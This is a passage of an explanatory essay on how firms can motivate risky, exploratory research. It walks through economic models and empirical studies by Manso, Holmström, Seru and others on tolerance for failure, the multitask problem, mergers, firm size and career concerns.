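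With a long-term contract, the firm avoids this by promising the researcher 17.9 for two successes. After the first success, that is more than three times what the firm needs to pay her to continue. A manager who wants to save money will be tempted to break the promise, and a researcher who expects this will use the known method from the start.

In Manso's model, whether a firm should offer researchers job security depends on what most tempts them away from exploring. If a researcher is mainly tempted to shirk, the threat of dismissal makes it cheaper to get her to explore. But if she is mainly tempted to stick with the known method, the firm should commit to keeping her even when it would later prefer to dismiss her.

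Executives can get these commitments in writing. Manso suggests share options that executives cannot use for several years, a lower exercise price if the first attempt fails, and "golden parachutes" (payments if they lose their jobs). For ordinary researchers, there may be no long-term measure of performance that a court could check, so firms rely on tenure or a culture of accepting failure.

Such a culture may not convince employees. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that used 25 branches to test new services. The bank told the team to expect 30% of its experiments to fail, but only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader said that too many failures would make the rest of the bank reject the team. Senior executives considered raising the target to 40%, but a higher target would not have removed that fear.

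A change of manager makes the problem worse, and longer projects are more likely to go through one. The new manager did not make the promise, may not believe in the project, and can blame its failure on the predecessor who approved it. A written bonus would survive the change, but an understanding that the first two years are for learning might not.

### A test with lemonade stands

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in laboratory experiments with 379 participants. In the main experiment, participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was the school, where customers wanted a very different drink. Ederer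 and Manso randomly assigned 144 participants to three pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Participants | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in the last period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 | 47 | 82% | 80% | 111 |

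The participants who earned nothing for the first ten periods spent longer on their decisions in those periods than the fixed-wage group and were more likely to write down their results, even though they could have idled. This is good evidence for Manso's mechanism, because models in which effort brings no learning predict that people will slack off when early results don't affect their pay.

The threat of dismissal removed much of the benefit of delayed pay. Ederer and Manso gave 71 other participants the same delayed pay but ended the experiment after ten periods for anyone who had earned less than 800 francs, the experiment's currency. Participants could reach this target without leaving the business district. Among those who reached it, only 45% finished at the school. Another 78 participants faced the same target but received 250 francs if they missed it, and 65% of those who continued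 finished at the school. These percentages exclude participants who missed the target, who made up 18% of one group and 27% of the other. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten periods, the threat still reduced the share at the school, but they could no longer distinguish the benefit of the 250 francs from chance.

Participants were assigned to schemes at random, so adventurous people could not have chosen the delayed one. But participants might have taken the scheme itself as a hint that exploring was a good idea. To check, Ederer and Manso showed 70 people both profit-sharing schemes and had each roll a die to determine which one applied. Of those who got delayed pay, 69% finished at the school, against 39% of the others.

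The experiment shows that delayed pay makes people more willing to explore. It cannot show that firms explore too little, because the experimenters designed the task so that the best strategy was a new one. The task also took only about an hour, with an average of only $24 at stake, and participants could trust the experimenter to pay.

### Scientists and start-ups with patient funders

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research in the United States, uses something like Manso's contract. It supports scientists instead of specific projects and is lenient at their first review. If it does not renew an award, it funds the scientist for two more years while they look for other money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly gives shorter grants for specific proposals and is stricter about renewing them.

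*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the investigators more closely. In the paper's preferred estimates, appointment raised a scientist's total papers by 39% and papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer age-adjusted citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

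Some of the difference may come from how carefully the institute chooses people. The science blog Nintil points out that the investigators already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers per person as the comparison group before their appointments. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, a much smaller change than the headline suggests. The institute also interviewed its candidates, so it could notice promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. Some of the comparison scientists may have matched the investigators only because of early luck, and would have fallen behind under any funder. An alternative estimate in the study, which Nintil considers less vulnerable to existing trends, is a 43% rise in top papers.

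A 35% rise in flops is roughly what one would expect from a 39% rise in papers, though Azoulay and colleagues thought it was hard to explain by talent alone, since better scientists should not fail more often. The stronger evidence for risk-taking is that hits rose faster than papers, but this is much less clear if the true rise in hits was 43%. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the investigators moved towards newer topics, which the theory explains better than a general increase in productivity does.

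The NIH has a similar scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists up to five years of flexible funding. According to an evaluation that Nintil reviews, the winners from 2004 to 2006 published more highly cited papers than the finalists who missed out. The winners already had slightly better records, though, so even this comparison doesn't remove selection bias. Eighty per cent of unsuccessful applicants did at least part of their proposed research anyway, and 24% did all of it. Spending the same money on randomly chosen ordinary grants would usually have produced more citations in total. Total citations are a poor measure of an award meant to produce a few exceptional results, but the difference does show that patient funding means giving up some output.

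*Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) measures venture capital investors' tolerance by their willingness to keep funding start-ups that were doing badly. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative after they listed on the stock market, and tolerance mattered most for companies with a high risk of failure. Tian and Wang report that neither innovative start-ups seeking out patient investors nor investors staying patient with promising start-ups explains this result. However, the sample includes only companies that survived long enough to list, so it would miss any hopeless companies that patient investors kept alive for years.

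Tian and Wang also found that investors were less tolerant when they were short of capital or worried about their own careers, especially if they had little experience. So an investor's promise of patience may depend on whether its own backers are patient.

A law against unfair dismissal could make a firm's promise more credible. Manso cites Acharya, Baghai-Wadji and Subramanian (2009), who found that strict limits on dismissal encourage innovation by firms. Researchers can study this in the United States, where employers can normally dismiss workers at will but state courts have adopted exceptions for wrongful discharge at different times. They can compare changes in patenting between states that adopted an exception and states that did not. This comparison removes permanent differences between the states, but patenting could still rise because a technology industry happened to grow when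 the rule was adopted, or because firms hired more carefully once dismissal became harder. These laws also protect every employee, whether or not the employee is exploring, so they only roughly approximate Manso's contract.

### What tolerance costs

If a firm tolerates failure in the wrong place, people will idle. Ederer and Manso showed this in a second experiment, in which 30 participants prospected for gold over two periods. Participants could stay at home, search a mountain that paid out half the time, or try a mountain that was either rich in both periods or empty in both. Each participant chose under every pay scheme.

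When the untested mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 people tried it first under delayed pay, compared with 9 under ordinary profit-sharing, which gave them a share of both periods' gold. An employer's expected profit would have been 91.2 with delayed pay and 87.2 with profit-sharing. When the chance was only 5%, 17 of the 30 people under delayed pay stayed at home in the first period, while nobody did under profit-sharing. Delayed pay reduced the employer's expected profit by about a fifth in this case, from 75.5 to 59.5.

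The mountain with a 5% chance of being rich was never worth trying, because even a rich one paid no more per period than the ordinary mountain did on a good day. A research project with the same odds might be worth trying if success paid a hundred times as much. But a firm has to know which kind of project it has before it can choose the right contract, and the researcher often knows this better than the firm does.

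Tolerance can also keep bad projects going. Manso notes that venture capital fund managers share in the profits but not the losses, which gives them a reason to keep funding a company for too long. He sees a possible benefit, since this reassures entrepreneurs that an early setback won't end their funding. For investors, that benefit has to outweigh the cost of funding failures, and much of the value of high-variance research comes from being able to stop projects that are failing.

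A firm can reduce this conflict by protecting the researcher rather than the project. In the two-period example, she keeps her job after a failure but gives up the new method. This is harder when one failed experiment is only weak evidence that an idea is bad. Nintil discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which funding many projects and quickly ending those that look unpromising produces the most breakthroughs. The model takes the set of projects as given, but if scientists know that funding will stop early, they may never propose projects that need several years to show any promise.

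### When an early success stops the work

In Manso's model, an early success is good news for the firm. In the example, the bonus needed to keep the researcher working falls from 10 to 5.4. *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts* (Mudekereza, 2026) finds that success can have the opposite effect. In this paper's model, the firm gives the researcher a set of theories about how the project might turn out and a probability for each. She accepts the probabilities but worries that all the theories are wrong. An early success that none of them explains makes her more worried, and Mudekereza proves that she can become so worried that no contract will persuade her to continue, which he calls a "breakthrough trap".

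A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Let λ measure how much she distrusts the theories. She protects herself against error by giving more weight to failure than a theory implies, and does so more strongly when λ is large or when she has a lot to lose from being wrong. If a theory gives a probability p of success, she values a bonus of b at

−(1/λ) ln(1 − p + p e^(−λb)).

The value of the bonus to her can't exceed −ln(1 − p)/λ, however large the bonus is. With p = 0.8, the limit is about 16 when λ is 0.1 but only 1.6 when λ is 1. If she values the effort of the work at 3, no bonus makes it worthwhile once her distrust, λ, is high enough.

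Mudekereza illustrates the trap with LK-99, a material that some scientists claimed in 2023 was a room-temperature superconductor. He imagines a scientist who gets an encouraging result, discovers that an impurity caused it, and sees no reason to expand the project. But she is right to stop, so the example does not show under-investment. The trap hurts the firm's owners only when the new method works and the researcher gives up because nobody can explain why it works.

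He suggests replacing the researcher after a success, since a newcomer would see the result without her confidence having been shaken. He cites Wasserman (2003), a study of 202 internet companies, which found that founders who reached major milestones were more likely to be replaced as chief executive. This is weak support for the theory, because a growing company may simply need a manager with different skills. He also suggests reporting results less precisely, so that each success is less of a shock, but this conflicts with Manso's advice to give prompt feedback.

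## Doing routine and exploratory work in the same firm

So far the researcher has had one project at a time, but most employees have several duties, and a company with products to sell has to keep its factories running while it looks for something new. Holmström argues that this mixture is one reason large firms do less innovative research, because the cost of motivating someone to do one job depends on their other jobs.

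### One employee with two kinds of work

A firm faces what economists call the multitask problem when, for example, an engineer maintains a product and also searches for its replacement. The firm can measure maintenance well by counting faults, but its measure of progress in the search is very noisy. If it pays her well for maintenance and little for the search, she will spend her time on maintenance. To keep her working on both, the firm has to make an hour of either equally rewarding. If that rate is high, her pay depends heavily on luck in the search, and she will want extra pay for taking that risk. A low rate gives her little reason to work hard at maintenance, where strong incentives would have cost the firm little because it can measure her work well.

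The pay formula from the risk-sharing model shows how large the loss can be. With k = 1 and r = 2 as before, suppose maintenance has the safe project's variance of 0.25, the search has the risky project's variance of 4.5, and the engineer cares about her total effort but not about how she divides it. If she does only maintenance, her best share of the result is 0.667. If she does both jobs and receives the same share of each result, the variances add up to 4.75, and her best share and her total effort both drop to 0.095. The surplus from incentives falls from 0.333 to 0.048.

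The firm could avoid this by paying her for maintenance alone and accepting that she will neglect the search, but only if it can see the results of her maintenance separately. If it sees only the combined result of her work, adding the search to her job costs the firm 0.286 in lost incentives. It would then turn down a search with an average return of 0.2, even though the search would be worth doing if a second engineer worked only on that.

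### Why risky projects belong together

Holmström's solution is to divide projects between employees according to how risky the projects are. He considers two identical employees and a set of projects that respond to effort in the same way but differ in variance. The firm sees only each employee's total result. He proves that one employee should have all the projects above some level of variance and the other all those below it.

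The proof works by swapping projects. Suppose Ana and Ben each have one safe project and one risky one, with the same variances as before. Ana receives 60% of her total result and Ben receives 10% of his. If Ana trades her risky project for Ben's safe one, neither changes how hard they work, because their shares are the same and all the projects respond equally to effort. Expected output therefore stays the same. But Ana's large share now applies to a variance of 0.5 instead of 4.75, and the combined cost of their exposure to risk falls from 1.76 to 0.27.

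After the swap, the firm can also choose new shares to suit the new jobs. The table gives the best shares in the simplest case, where an hour of work adds the same amount to any project.

| | One safe and one risky project each | Ana has both safe projects, Ben both risky ones |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of Ana's total, Ben's total | 4.75, 4.75 | 0.50, 9.00 |
| Best share for Ana, for Ben | 0.095, 0.095 | 0.500, 0.053 |
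| Combined surplus from incentives | 0.095 | 0.276 |

Sorting the projects nearly triples the surplus, but all of the gain comes from the safe ones. Ben works less than before, and if he and Ana used to divide their time evenly, effort on the risky projects has fallen from 0.095 to 0.053 units. The result explains why a firm should separate exploration from routine work, but it doesn't show that anyone will put more effort into exploration. To get that effort, the firm would need something like closer supervision or the delayed rewards in Manso's model, which are easier to use on people who only explore.

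Holmström adds that separate departments may not be enough, because a manager above them still has to divide her attention between routine and exploratory work. He therefore expects different firms to do the two kinds of work. He warns that this conclusion may change if researchers know more than the firm about how good their projects are.

*Organization of Innovation and Capital Markets* (Orman, 2015) models a similar problem for investors. An investor hires a manager to find a talented scientist, but sees only the total output of the manager's team. If the team also includes production engineers, one of them may make the invention by chance, and the manager can misreport who made it. This makes it hard to reward the manager for finding a good scientist, or the scientist for working hard. A company that does only research avoids this problem because it has no production engineers on the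 team.

However, separation has drawbacks in Orman's model. Engineers who talk to scientists are more likely to invent something, and a research company has no product revenue to offer lenders as security. A combined firm therefore does better when capital markets work badly. It can also do better when an invention would be very valuable, because losing the engineers' contribution then matters more. The model therefore doesn't imply that long shots with the largest payoffs always belong in separate companies. Orman uses it to explain why the share of US research and development done by firms with fewer than 500 employees rose from under 5% in 1980 to nearly 20% in 2001, as venture capital grew. The timing fits this explanation, but much else changed in those two decades.

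### What happens to the share price in a merger

A large firm could try to give its employees the incentives of an independent inventor by letting them keep their patents. But they would use the firm's laboratories and staff without paying for them, so they would favour expensive projects and ones that improved their own job prospects. The firm could charge them for what they used, but Holmström points out that even a well-meaning firm doesn't know its true capital costs, and this one would have a reason to overcharge them.

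When a small company is publicly traded, its share price gives a running estimate of how well its managers are doing. Holmström suspects that outside investors know less than people inside a firm, but the investors' opinion is still useful because they lose money if they are wrong. If a corporation buys the company, the shares usually stop trading, and investors can no longer separate its value from that of everything else the corporation owns.

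General Motors tried to prevent this when it bought EDS, a data-processing company, in the 1980s. It issued a special class of shares whose value depended on EDS's performance, and EDS's managers received large holdings. The two managements then argued over transfer prices, the prices one part of a company charges another. Because General Motors had the controlling rights, it could influence the value of the managers' shares, and they could no longer bargain as they had before the merger. Legal protections for the shareholders helped, but they made the shares a less direct measure of EDS's value, and few investors were interested in trading the shares.

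Holmström concluded that the new price measured the managers' contribution less well than the old one had. This is one case, and he was writing only a few years after the merger. But the same problem would arise for any research unit that does most of its business with its parent, because the parent would largely determine how successful the unit looked.

### Why weak measurement leads to rules

Without a reliable measure of results, a firm has to rely on managers' opinions of their staff. Employees then spend time trying to impress their manager, which Paul Milgrom called an influence cost in 1988. The manager can't ignore these efforts, because he needs to find out who is good at what. He may even trade good reviews for personal favours, at the shareholders' expense rather than his own, as it would be if he owned the firm.

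Firms respond by limiting what managers may decide. They cap the number of bonuses, demand documents to justify them, and link pay to seniority or attendance. An auditor can check such things, but they reveal little about how good someone's research was. Deciding whether a failed experiment was worth trying requires the kind of personal judgement that the rules exclude.

Firms may also restrict how people spend their time, as in Holmström's comparison of home and office work. In another small model of his, the people with the least predictable work get the least freedom. A researcher divides her working time between the firm's project and a side project whose returns she keeps. Suppose all her time on the firm's project is worth 1. The side project pays 1.5 per unit of time for the first fifth of her time and 0.5 after that, so spending a fifth of her time on it would raise the total value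 to 1.1. But to stop her spending all her time there, the firm must give her just over half of the main project's result, which exposes her to risk. If r = 2, that risk costs about a quarter of the project's variance. With a variance of 0.25, the cost is 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 gained, so the firm should allow the side project. With a variance of 4.5, the cost is 1.1, and the firm does better to ban the side project and pay a flat wage.

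Layers of approval especially disadvantage unfamiliar projects. Suppose each manager approves a familiar project 95% of the time and an equally good but unfamiliar one 70% of the time, and that they judge independently. If four managers must approve, 81% of the familiar projects pass but only 24% of the unfamiliar ones. Extra layers also stop bad projects, so a firm may want them anyway. Holmström suggests that senior managers may also reject projects out of self-interest, because a new technology can threaten those whose expertise lies in the old one.

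Firms also like to reward people with promotions, because favouritism is easier to spot when the favourite has to do a harder job in public. But promotions favour people who would make good managers, and Holmström notes that innovators often do not make good managers. His example is Steve Jobs, whom Apple's chief executive wanted out of the company.

Holmström takes the survival of bureaucracy in competitive industries as a sign that it does something useful. He is less sure about central control of investment budgets, which might mean that headquarters is good at distributing money or might just be a by-product of the other rules.

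### Comparing completed and failed takeovers

*Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) tested whether joining a large, diversified firm makes a company's research less novel. Seru compared companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose mergers fell through. Comparing conglomerates with independent companies would be misleading, because a conglomerate may buy companies that have already had their best idea. He read news reports about the failed deals and kept only those that seemed to have collapsed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987.

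He measured novelty by how often later patents cited a company's patents. After a merger, novelty fell by about 60% relative to companies whose deals had failed. The fall occurred only in mergers between different lines of business, and it was larger when the buyer was already moving a lot of money between its divisions.

Departures don't explain the result, since inventors left at similar rates whether or not the merger went through. The average inventor's patents had less than half their earlier impact after a takeover. This fits Seru's explanation, which is close to Holmström's account of influence costs. If headquarters can move money between divisions, researchers have a reason to exaggerate their prospects, and senior managers who expect this avoid novel projects whose merits they can't judge.

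The evidence is less favourable to the argument about share prices. A company that merges with a competitor normally loses its separate share price too, yet research did not become less novel after those mergers. Perhaps a buyer in the same business understands the research well enough not to need the price. If so, the damage comes from having an owner in a different business, and losing the share price does little harm by itself.

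Seru also found no difference between the two groups in stock market value or accounting performance. He suggests that the buyers made up for the loss in other ways, but the lost research may also have been worth little to shareholders. The 60% fall in citations per patent therefore does not prove that the firms invested less in research than would have been most profitable for their owners.

Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison of completed and withdrawn mergers and also found that the acquired companies became less innovative. However, they found that the combined firms' research spending became significantly more productive after mergers, and that conglomerates in general spent less on research than single-business firms but got more innovation from it.

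### Engineers in small and large firms

Zenger (1994), in *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, studied employment contracts using data from 912 current and former engineers of two large technology companies. The results generally supported his predictions that small firms tie pay more closely to performance than large firms do, attract and keep engineers of higher ability, and get more effort from them.

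One reason may be that one person's contribution is easier to notice in a small group. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts when the employer sees only the team's total output. Suppose each member's output varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one slacker lowers the total by 1. That drop is half a standard deviation of the total in a team of four, but only a tenth in a team of a hundred, where it is much harder to tell from bad luck.

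But Zenger's engineers were not randomly assigned to firms, and those who left a large company for a small one may already have been different from those who stayed. *The Small Firm Effect and the Entrepreneurial Spawning of Scientists and Engineers* found that small firms attract people who already value autonomy. It also found signs of sorting by ability, possibly because able people prefer to work where pay depends more on performance. Stronger incentives could cause that sorting, as Zenger argued, but some of the extra effort may then come from the kind of people who join small firms rather than from their contracts.

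The result is also hard to apply to high-variance research. Under both the risk-sharing model and Manso's model, firms should avoid strong rewards for immediate results when a project is exploratory. If small firms tie pay more closely to performance, that may help them with engineering work whose results they can measure, without making them more willing to attempt long shots. Zenger's hypotheses concerned talent and effort, which don't show how risky the projects were.

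### The dispute over firm size

Many studies find that innovation grows more slowly than firm size. Clancy's *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* describes two that don't rely on patents. Josh Lerner counted financial innovations reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, and Acs and Audretsch used a database of new products, processes and services drawn from about 100 trade journals. Both studies found that larger firms produced fewer innovations relative to their size.

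Knott and Vieregger (2016), in *Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle*, argue that such counts underrate large firms. Using a different measure of research productivity, they found that research spending and productivity both rise with firm size. *Large Firms Actually Are Good At Innovation, Too*, from ITIF, a US think tank that often defends big companies, explains that large firms do more work on small improvements and better production methods, which rarely lead to patents. The productivity effect it reports is tiny. A firm with 10% more revenue gets 0.14% more from its research, so one with a hundred times the revenue would get only about 7% more.

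Knott and Vieregger also found that firms do more incremental work and less radical work as they grow. Holmström predicted this pattern, but ITIF's *The National Economic Council Gets It Wrong* gives a simpler explanation, taken from Cohen and Klepper. An improvement that saves $1 per unit is worth $10 million a year to a firm that makes 10 million units and only $100,000 to one that makes 100,000. A product that creates a new market may be worth about the same to either. A large firm will therefore fund many small improvements that a small firm would skip, so radical projects will make up a smaller part of its research even if it funds every good one.

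In Knott and Vieregger's data, no kind of research was less productive in larger firms. This is some evidence that size doesn't make radical research inefficient, but the radical projects that large firms approved are a poor guide to the ones they turned down.

Small firms might also be doing too much radical research, as Holmström cautioned, since they may have to innovate to stand out or compete with larger ones. A survey that ITIF cites found small companies over five times as likely as large ones to abandon a technology project. They may start too many bad projects, sensibly stop projects early, or run out of money. So we can't tell from the difference between small and large firms which do closer to the right amount of radical research.

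Supporters of large firms also argue that such firms can pool more risks and wait longer for results. The best evidence for this comes from the wave of mergers between 1895 and 1904, when more than 2,600 US firms combined into giants such as U.S. Steel. *Factories of Ideas* (Creanza, 2025) compares merged firms with similar firms that had not merged, and counts the earlier patents of all the companies that went into each merger. Among firms that already held patents, merging raised patenting about fourfold and breakthroughs (patents that were both novel and influential) about sixfold.

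Breakthroughs rose by 13% overall between 1905 and 1940. They rose by about 30% in fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, and fell by nearly 7% elsewhere. Creanza's estimates combine the effects of size and market power, and corporate research had barely begun in this period. Still, the estimates are hard to reconcile with a general rule that large firms are bad at high-variance research. They conflict less with Seru's findings, because four in five of these mergers joined only direct competitors.

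### A protected unit inside a large firm

Much of the gain that Creanza found came from corporate laboratories. Inventors within 50 kilometres of one of their firm's laboratories produced about half of the increase in breakthroughs among firms that already held patents. Individual inventors became more productive when they joined a firm with a laboratory, so hiring better people doesn't fully explain the gain. A laboratory also groups exploratory work together and separates it from the factory floor, broadly in line with Holmström's assignment result, although Creanza attributes the laboratories' success to systematic, collaborative research.

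So a large firm can keep exploratory work in-house but separate it from routine work. Holmström advised established firms that wanted more innovation to give their innovative units more independence and more responsibility for their own finances. *Firm Boundaries Matter* reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to let their divisions control research budgets. But Koh and colleagues found higher research productivity where senior executives coordinated innovation across the firm. Both findings may be right, since novelty and productivity differ, but neither shows that changing who controls the budget would change the research.

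Long-term incentive pay may help firms that centralise their research. Lerner and Wulf found that, among these firms, those that gave their research heads more stock options and restricted shares had patents that were cited more often. They couldn't tell whether these heads chose better projects or hired better people.

An internal unit's independence depends on a promise, much like the tolerance for failure in Manso's model. A new chief executive can break that promise by cutting the unit's budget or asking it to help with this year's product. Seru found that conglomerates entered more alliances and joint ventures after their acquisitions, and that about 40% of the fall in novelty occurred in acquisitions whose buyers later did this. These buyers may have moved their more novel research to outside partners, whose contracts are harder for headquarters to change than an internal budget.

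## What a failed project does to a reputation

Even when a research unit has a secure budget, its staff will one day want other jobs, and its parent company needs lenders and shareholders. Future employers, lenders and share buyers see little of the research, so they judge by results. Employers use them to judge a manager's ability, lenders to judge whether the firm will repay its debts, and share buyers to judge its likely profits. A failed project can damage all three reputations, but the desire to protect each one discourages a different kind of project.

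### How employers learn whether a manager is able

Economists use the term career concerns for the way that wanting to look able to future employers affects a person's choices today. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first appeared in 1982, showed that career concerns can help or hurt a firm. A manager cares about what a project does for her reputation, while the firm cares about its financial return, so the best project for her may not be the best for the firm.

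Suppose nobody knows whether a manager is able, including the manager, and employers put the probability at 0.5. A risky project succeeds with probability 0.4 if she is able and 0.1 if she is not. After seeing the result, employers use Bayes' rule to revise their belief, based on how likely that result was if she is able and if she is not.

- The project succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. Success raises the belief that she is able to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.
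- It fails with probability 0.75. Failure lowers the belief to 0.3/0.75 = 0.4.

The average belief afterwards is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as before the project. This is true of any project, because employers who expected to think less of her on average would think less of her already. Failure is three times as likely as success, but it lowers her standing by only a third as much as success would raise it.

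So whether she avoids the risky project depends on how much each level of reputation is worth to her. In the table, she normally earns 100 times the probability others assign to her being able, and a safe project reveals nothing about her ability.

| How her career depends on the belief | Expected pay after the safe project | Expected pay after the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Pay is always 100 times the belief | 50 | 50 |
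| Below 0.45 the firm dismisses her and she earns 20 elsewhere | 50 | 35 |
| Above 0.7 she wins a promotion that doubles her pay | 50 | 70 |
| Pay can rise but never fall | 50 | 57.5 |

Only the threat of dismissal deters her from taking the risk, and the firm would have to offer a bonus of 60 for success to offset it. The chance of a promotion makes her want to take risks, even if the project is bad for the firm.

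Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, gives a general rule for how reputation affects the choice between a safe and a risky project. Let V(p) be the value of a person's career when employers believe with probability p that she is able. If the safe project reveals nothing about her ability, taking the risky one changes the expected value of her career by about ½V″(p) times the variance of employers' belief after the result. She loses if V is concave, meaning that a fall in standing hurts more than an equal rise helps, and gains if V is convex. If V is a straight line, reputation has no effect on the choice.

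Lukyanov also claims that where V is concave, an expert becomes more cautious as her reputation improves. His proof does not establish this, and it cannot be true at every level of reputation. Once employers are nearly certain that she is able, no single result will change their minds, so the deterrent has to shrink again.

The example with a dismissal line at 0.45 shows a similar pattern, in which the most cautious managers are those just above the line. If employers put the probability that a manager is able at 0.9, she would have to fail six times in a row to fall below the line. A manager already at 0.4 will lose her job unless something changes, and a success would lift her to 0.73, so she has a strong reason to gamble. In firms that reward people mainly by promotion, Holmström expected those with good chances of promotion to be cautious, and they may also have something to lose from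 one bad result.

### Why a long shot may be safer for her than a moderate risk

The damage from a failure depends on how surprising it is. The next table compares three projects for a manager who starts at 0.5.

| Project | Chance of success if able, if not | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Risky | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
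| Long shot | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Almost everybody fails at the long shot, so failing at it reveals very little. With the dismissal line at 0.45, she has a 23% chance of losing her job if she takes the routine project, 75% if she takes the risky one and 0% if she takes the long shot. She could fail at six long shots and still be above the line.

The most extreme projects should worry a researcher least, which counts against the idea that career concerns explain a shortage of high-variance research. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) finds that experts grow more cautious as their reputation improves if, at a high reputation, failure is stronger evidence of low ability than success is of high ability. With a long shot, success is the stronger evidence.

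However, the calculation assumes that employers know the odds. An outsider may see only that she spent three years on something that produced nothing. If he mistakes the long shot for a project of the middle kind, his belief falls to 0.4, and if he mistakes it for routine work, his belief falls to 0.11. Career concerns should therefore deter long shots most where outsiders cannot tell how hard the problem was.

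A second difficulty arises even if they can. If failing at a long shot doesn't hurt a researcher's reputation, someone who suspects she lacks ability, or who wants to do very little work, can hide this by choosing one. Employers who realise this will think less of people just for choosing long shots.

### Insuring the manager and rationing her budget

The last row of the first table, where pay can rise but never fall, is close to what a firm would choose if its managers disliked risk. Holmström and Joan Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, studied a manager who does not mind effort but worries about what her projects will reveal about her talent. The best contract insures her against bad news by making her wage work like an option on her reputation. Her wage rises if employers come to think better of her and does not fall if they think worse.

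This makes her too willing to take risks. In the example, she gains 7.5 on average from the risky project, and she would gain just as much if it lost money for the firm. The firm therefore has to limit how much she can invest. Holmström and Ricart i Costa show that giving her a fixed amount of capital works better than charging her for it, which may be why firms so often control investment budgets centrally.

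Their argument offers an explanation other than timidity for why firms set aside a fixed sum each year and turn down many proposals, which was one of the facts that started the puzzle. If managers are insured against failure, they will propose too much investment, and a firm that refuses many of their proposals may be investing about the right amount. Rationing is evidence of under-investment only if the rejected projects were worth more than they cost.

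Tenure and severance pay can also protect people from a bad result. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) finds that whether experts give safe advice or advice that risks their reputation depends on how concave their rewards are, and suggests both protections as ways to weaken the distortion. In the table, severance pay that raised her income after dismissal from 20 to 40 would make the risky project as good for her as the safe one.

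### Whether to publish failures

A firm or a profession could also change who hears about a failure. Some scientific journals accept a study based on its design, before anyone knows the result, and publish it whatever the outcome. Lukyanov argues that these "Registered Reports" should encourage established scientists to do risky research, because a null result would still appear on their record as a piece of work. He also expects a smaller share of their risky studies to succeed, because they would no longer attempt only the most promising ones. He explains how to test these predictions but does not report a test.

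*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) argues instead for secrecy. When career concerns deter experts from taking desirable risks, confidentiality protects their reputations if they fail, in a way that transparency does not.

The disagreement is about what happens to a researcher whose failure stays hidden. In Lukyanov's model, she earns nothing after a failure that leaves no record, as if she had left the profession. If pay is 100 times her standing with employers, a risky project is worth 50 to her when all failures are published, but only 35 when half of them leave no record. If she instead has other work to show and employers never learn that she tried, her standing stays at 0.5 after a hidden failure, and the project is worth 57.5. The first case fits an academic who needs publications, while the second fits a company employee with several projects. Secrecy protects the employee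 less once employers know that firms hide failures, because they will wonder whether anyone without a recent success has a hidden failure.

### Failing in company and standing out

John Maynard Keynes remarked that it is better for a reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) showed when it is rational to act on this belief. Their key assumption is that able managers tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same evidence, while less able managers' mistakes are unrelated.

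Suppose two managers each have an even chance of being able, and each must judge whether a new method will work. Able managers judge correctly 80% of the time and always agree with each other. The others are guessing. If employers think that both managers followed their own judgement, they will form these beliefs about either one:

| Result | Belief that she is able |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.65 |
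| She is right, the other wrong | 0.53 |
| Both wrong | 0.46 |
| She is wrong, the other right | 0.13 |

A manager who follows her colleague does better whether the decision turns out well or badly. If managers are dismissed when the estimated probability that they are able falls below 0.45, she would keep her job after a shared failure but lose it after failing alone. If able managers' mistakes were unrelated, that probability would be 0.29 after a wrong decision whatever her colleague had done, and she would have no reason to follow.

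Herding is different from caution, since an industry can herd onto a risky method as easily as a safe one. Each firm's project may then have high variance, but all the projects depend on the same idea. Herding reduces variety because firms avoid methods that nobody else is trying, even those with good odds.

Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*. In their model, each manager privately knows how good her information is. Someone with good information should react strongly to it, so a young manager exaggerates her reactions to look well informed. Later the same wish makes her stubborn, because a sharp change of course would suggest that her earlier decisions were wrong. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) describes a related result by Dasgupta and Prat, in which unskilled fund managers trade to stand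 out and may take unnecessary risks in doing so.

Scharfstein and Stein's managers do not know whether they are able, so they copy other managers, while Prendergast and Stole's managers know they are able and try to prove it. Research staff probably include both kinds. For high-variance research, the stubbornness of senior managers may do more harm than the boldness of junior ones does good, because much of the value of a long shot comes from being able to stop it, and a senior manager who started one has a reason to keep it going.

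### A firm's reputation with lenders

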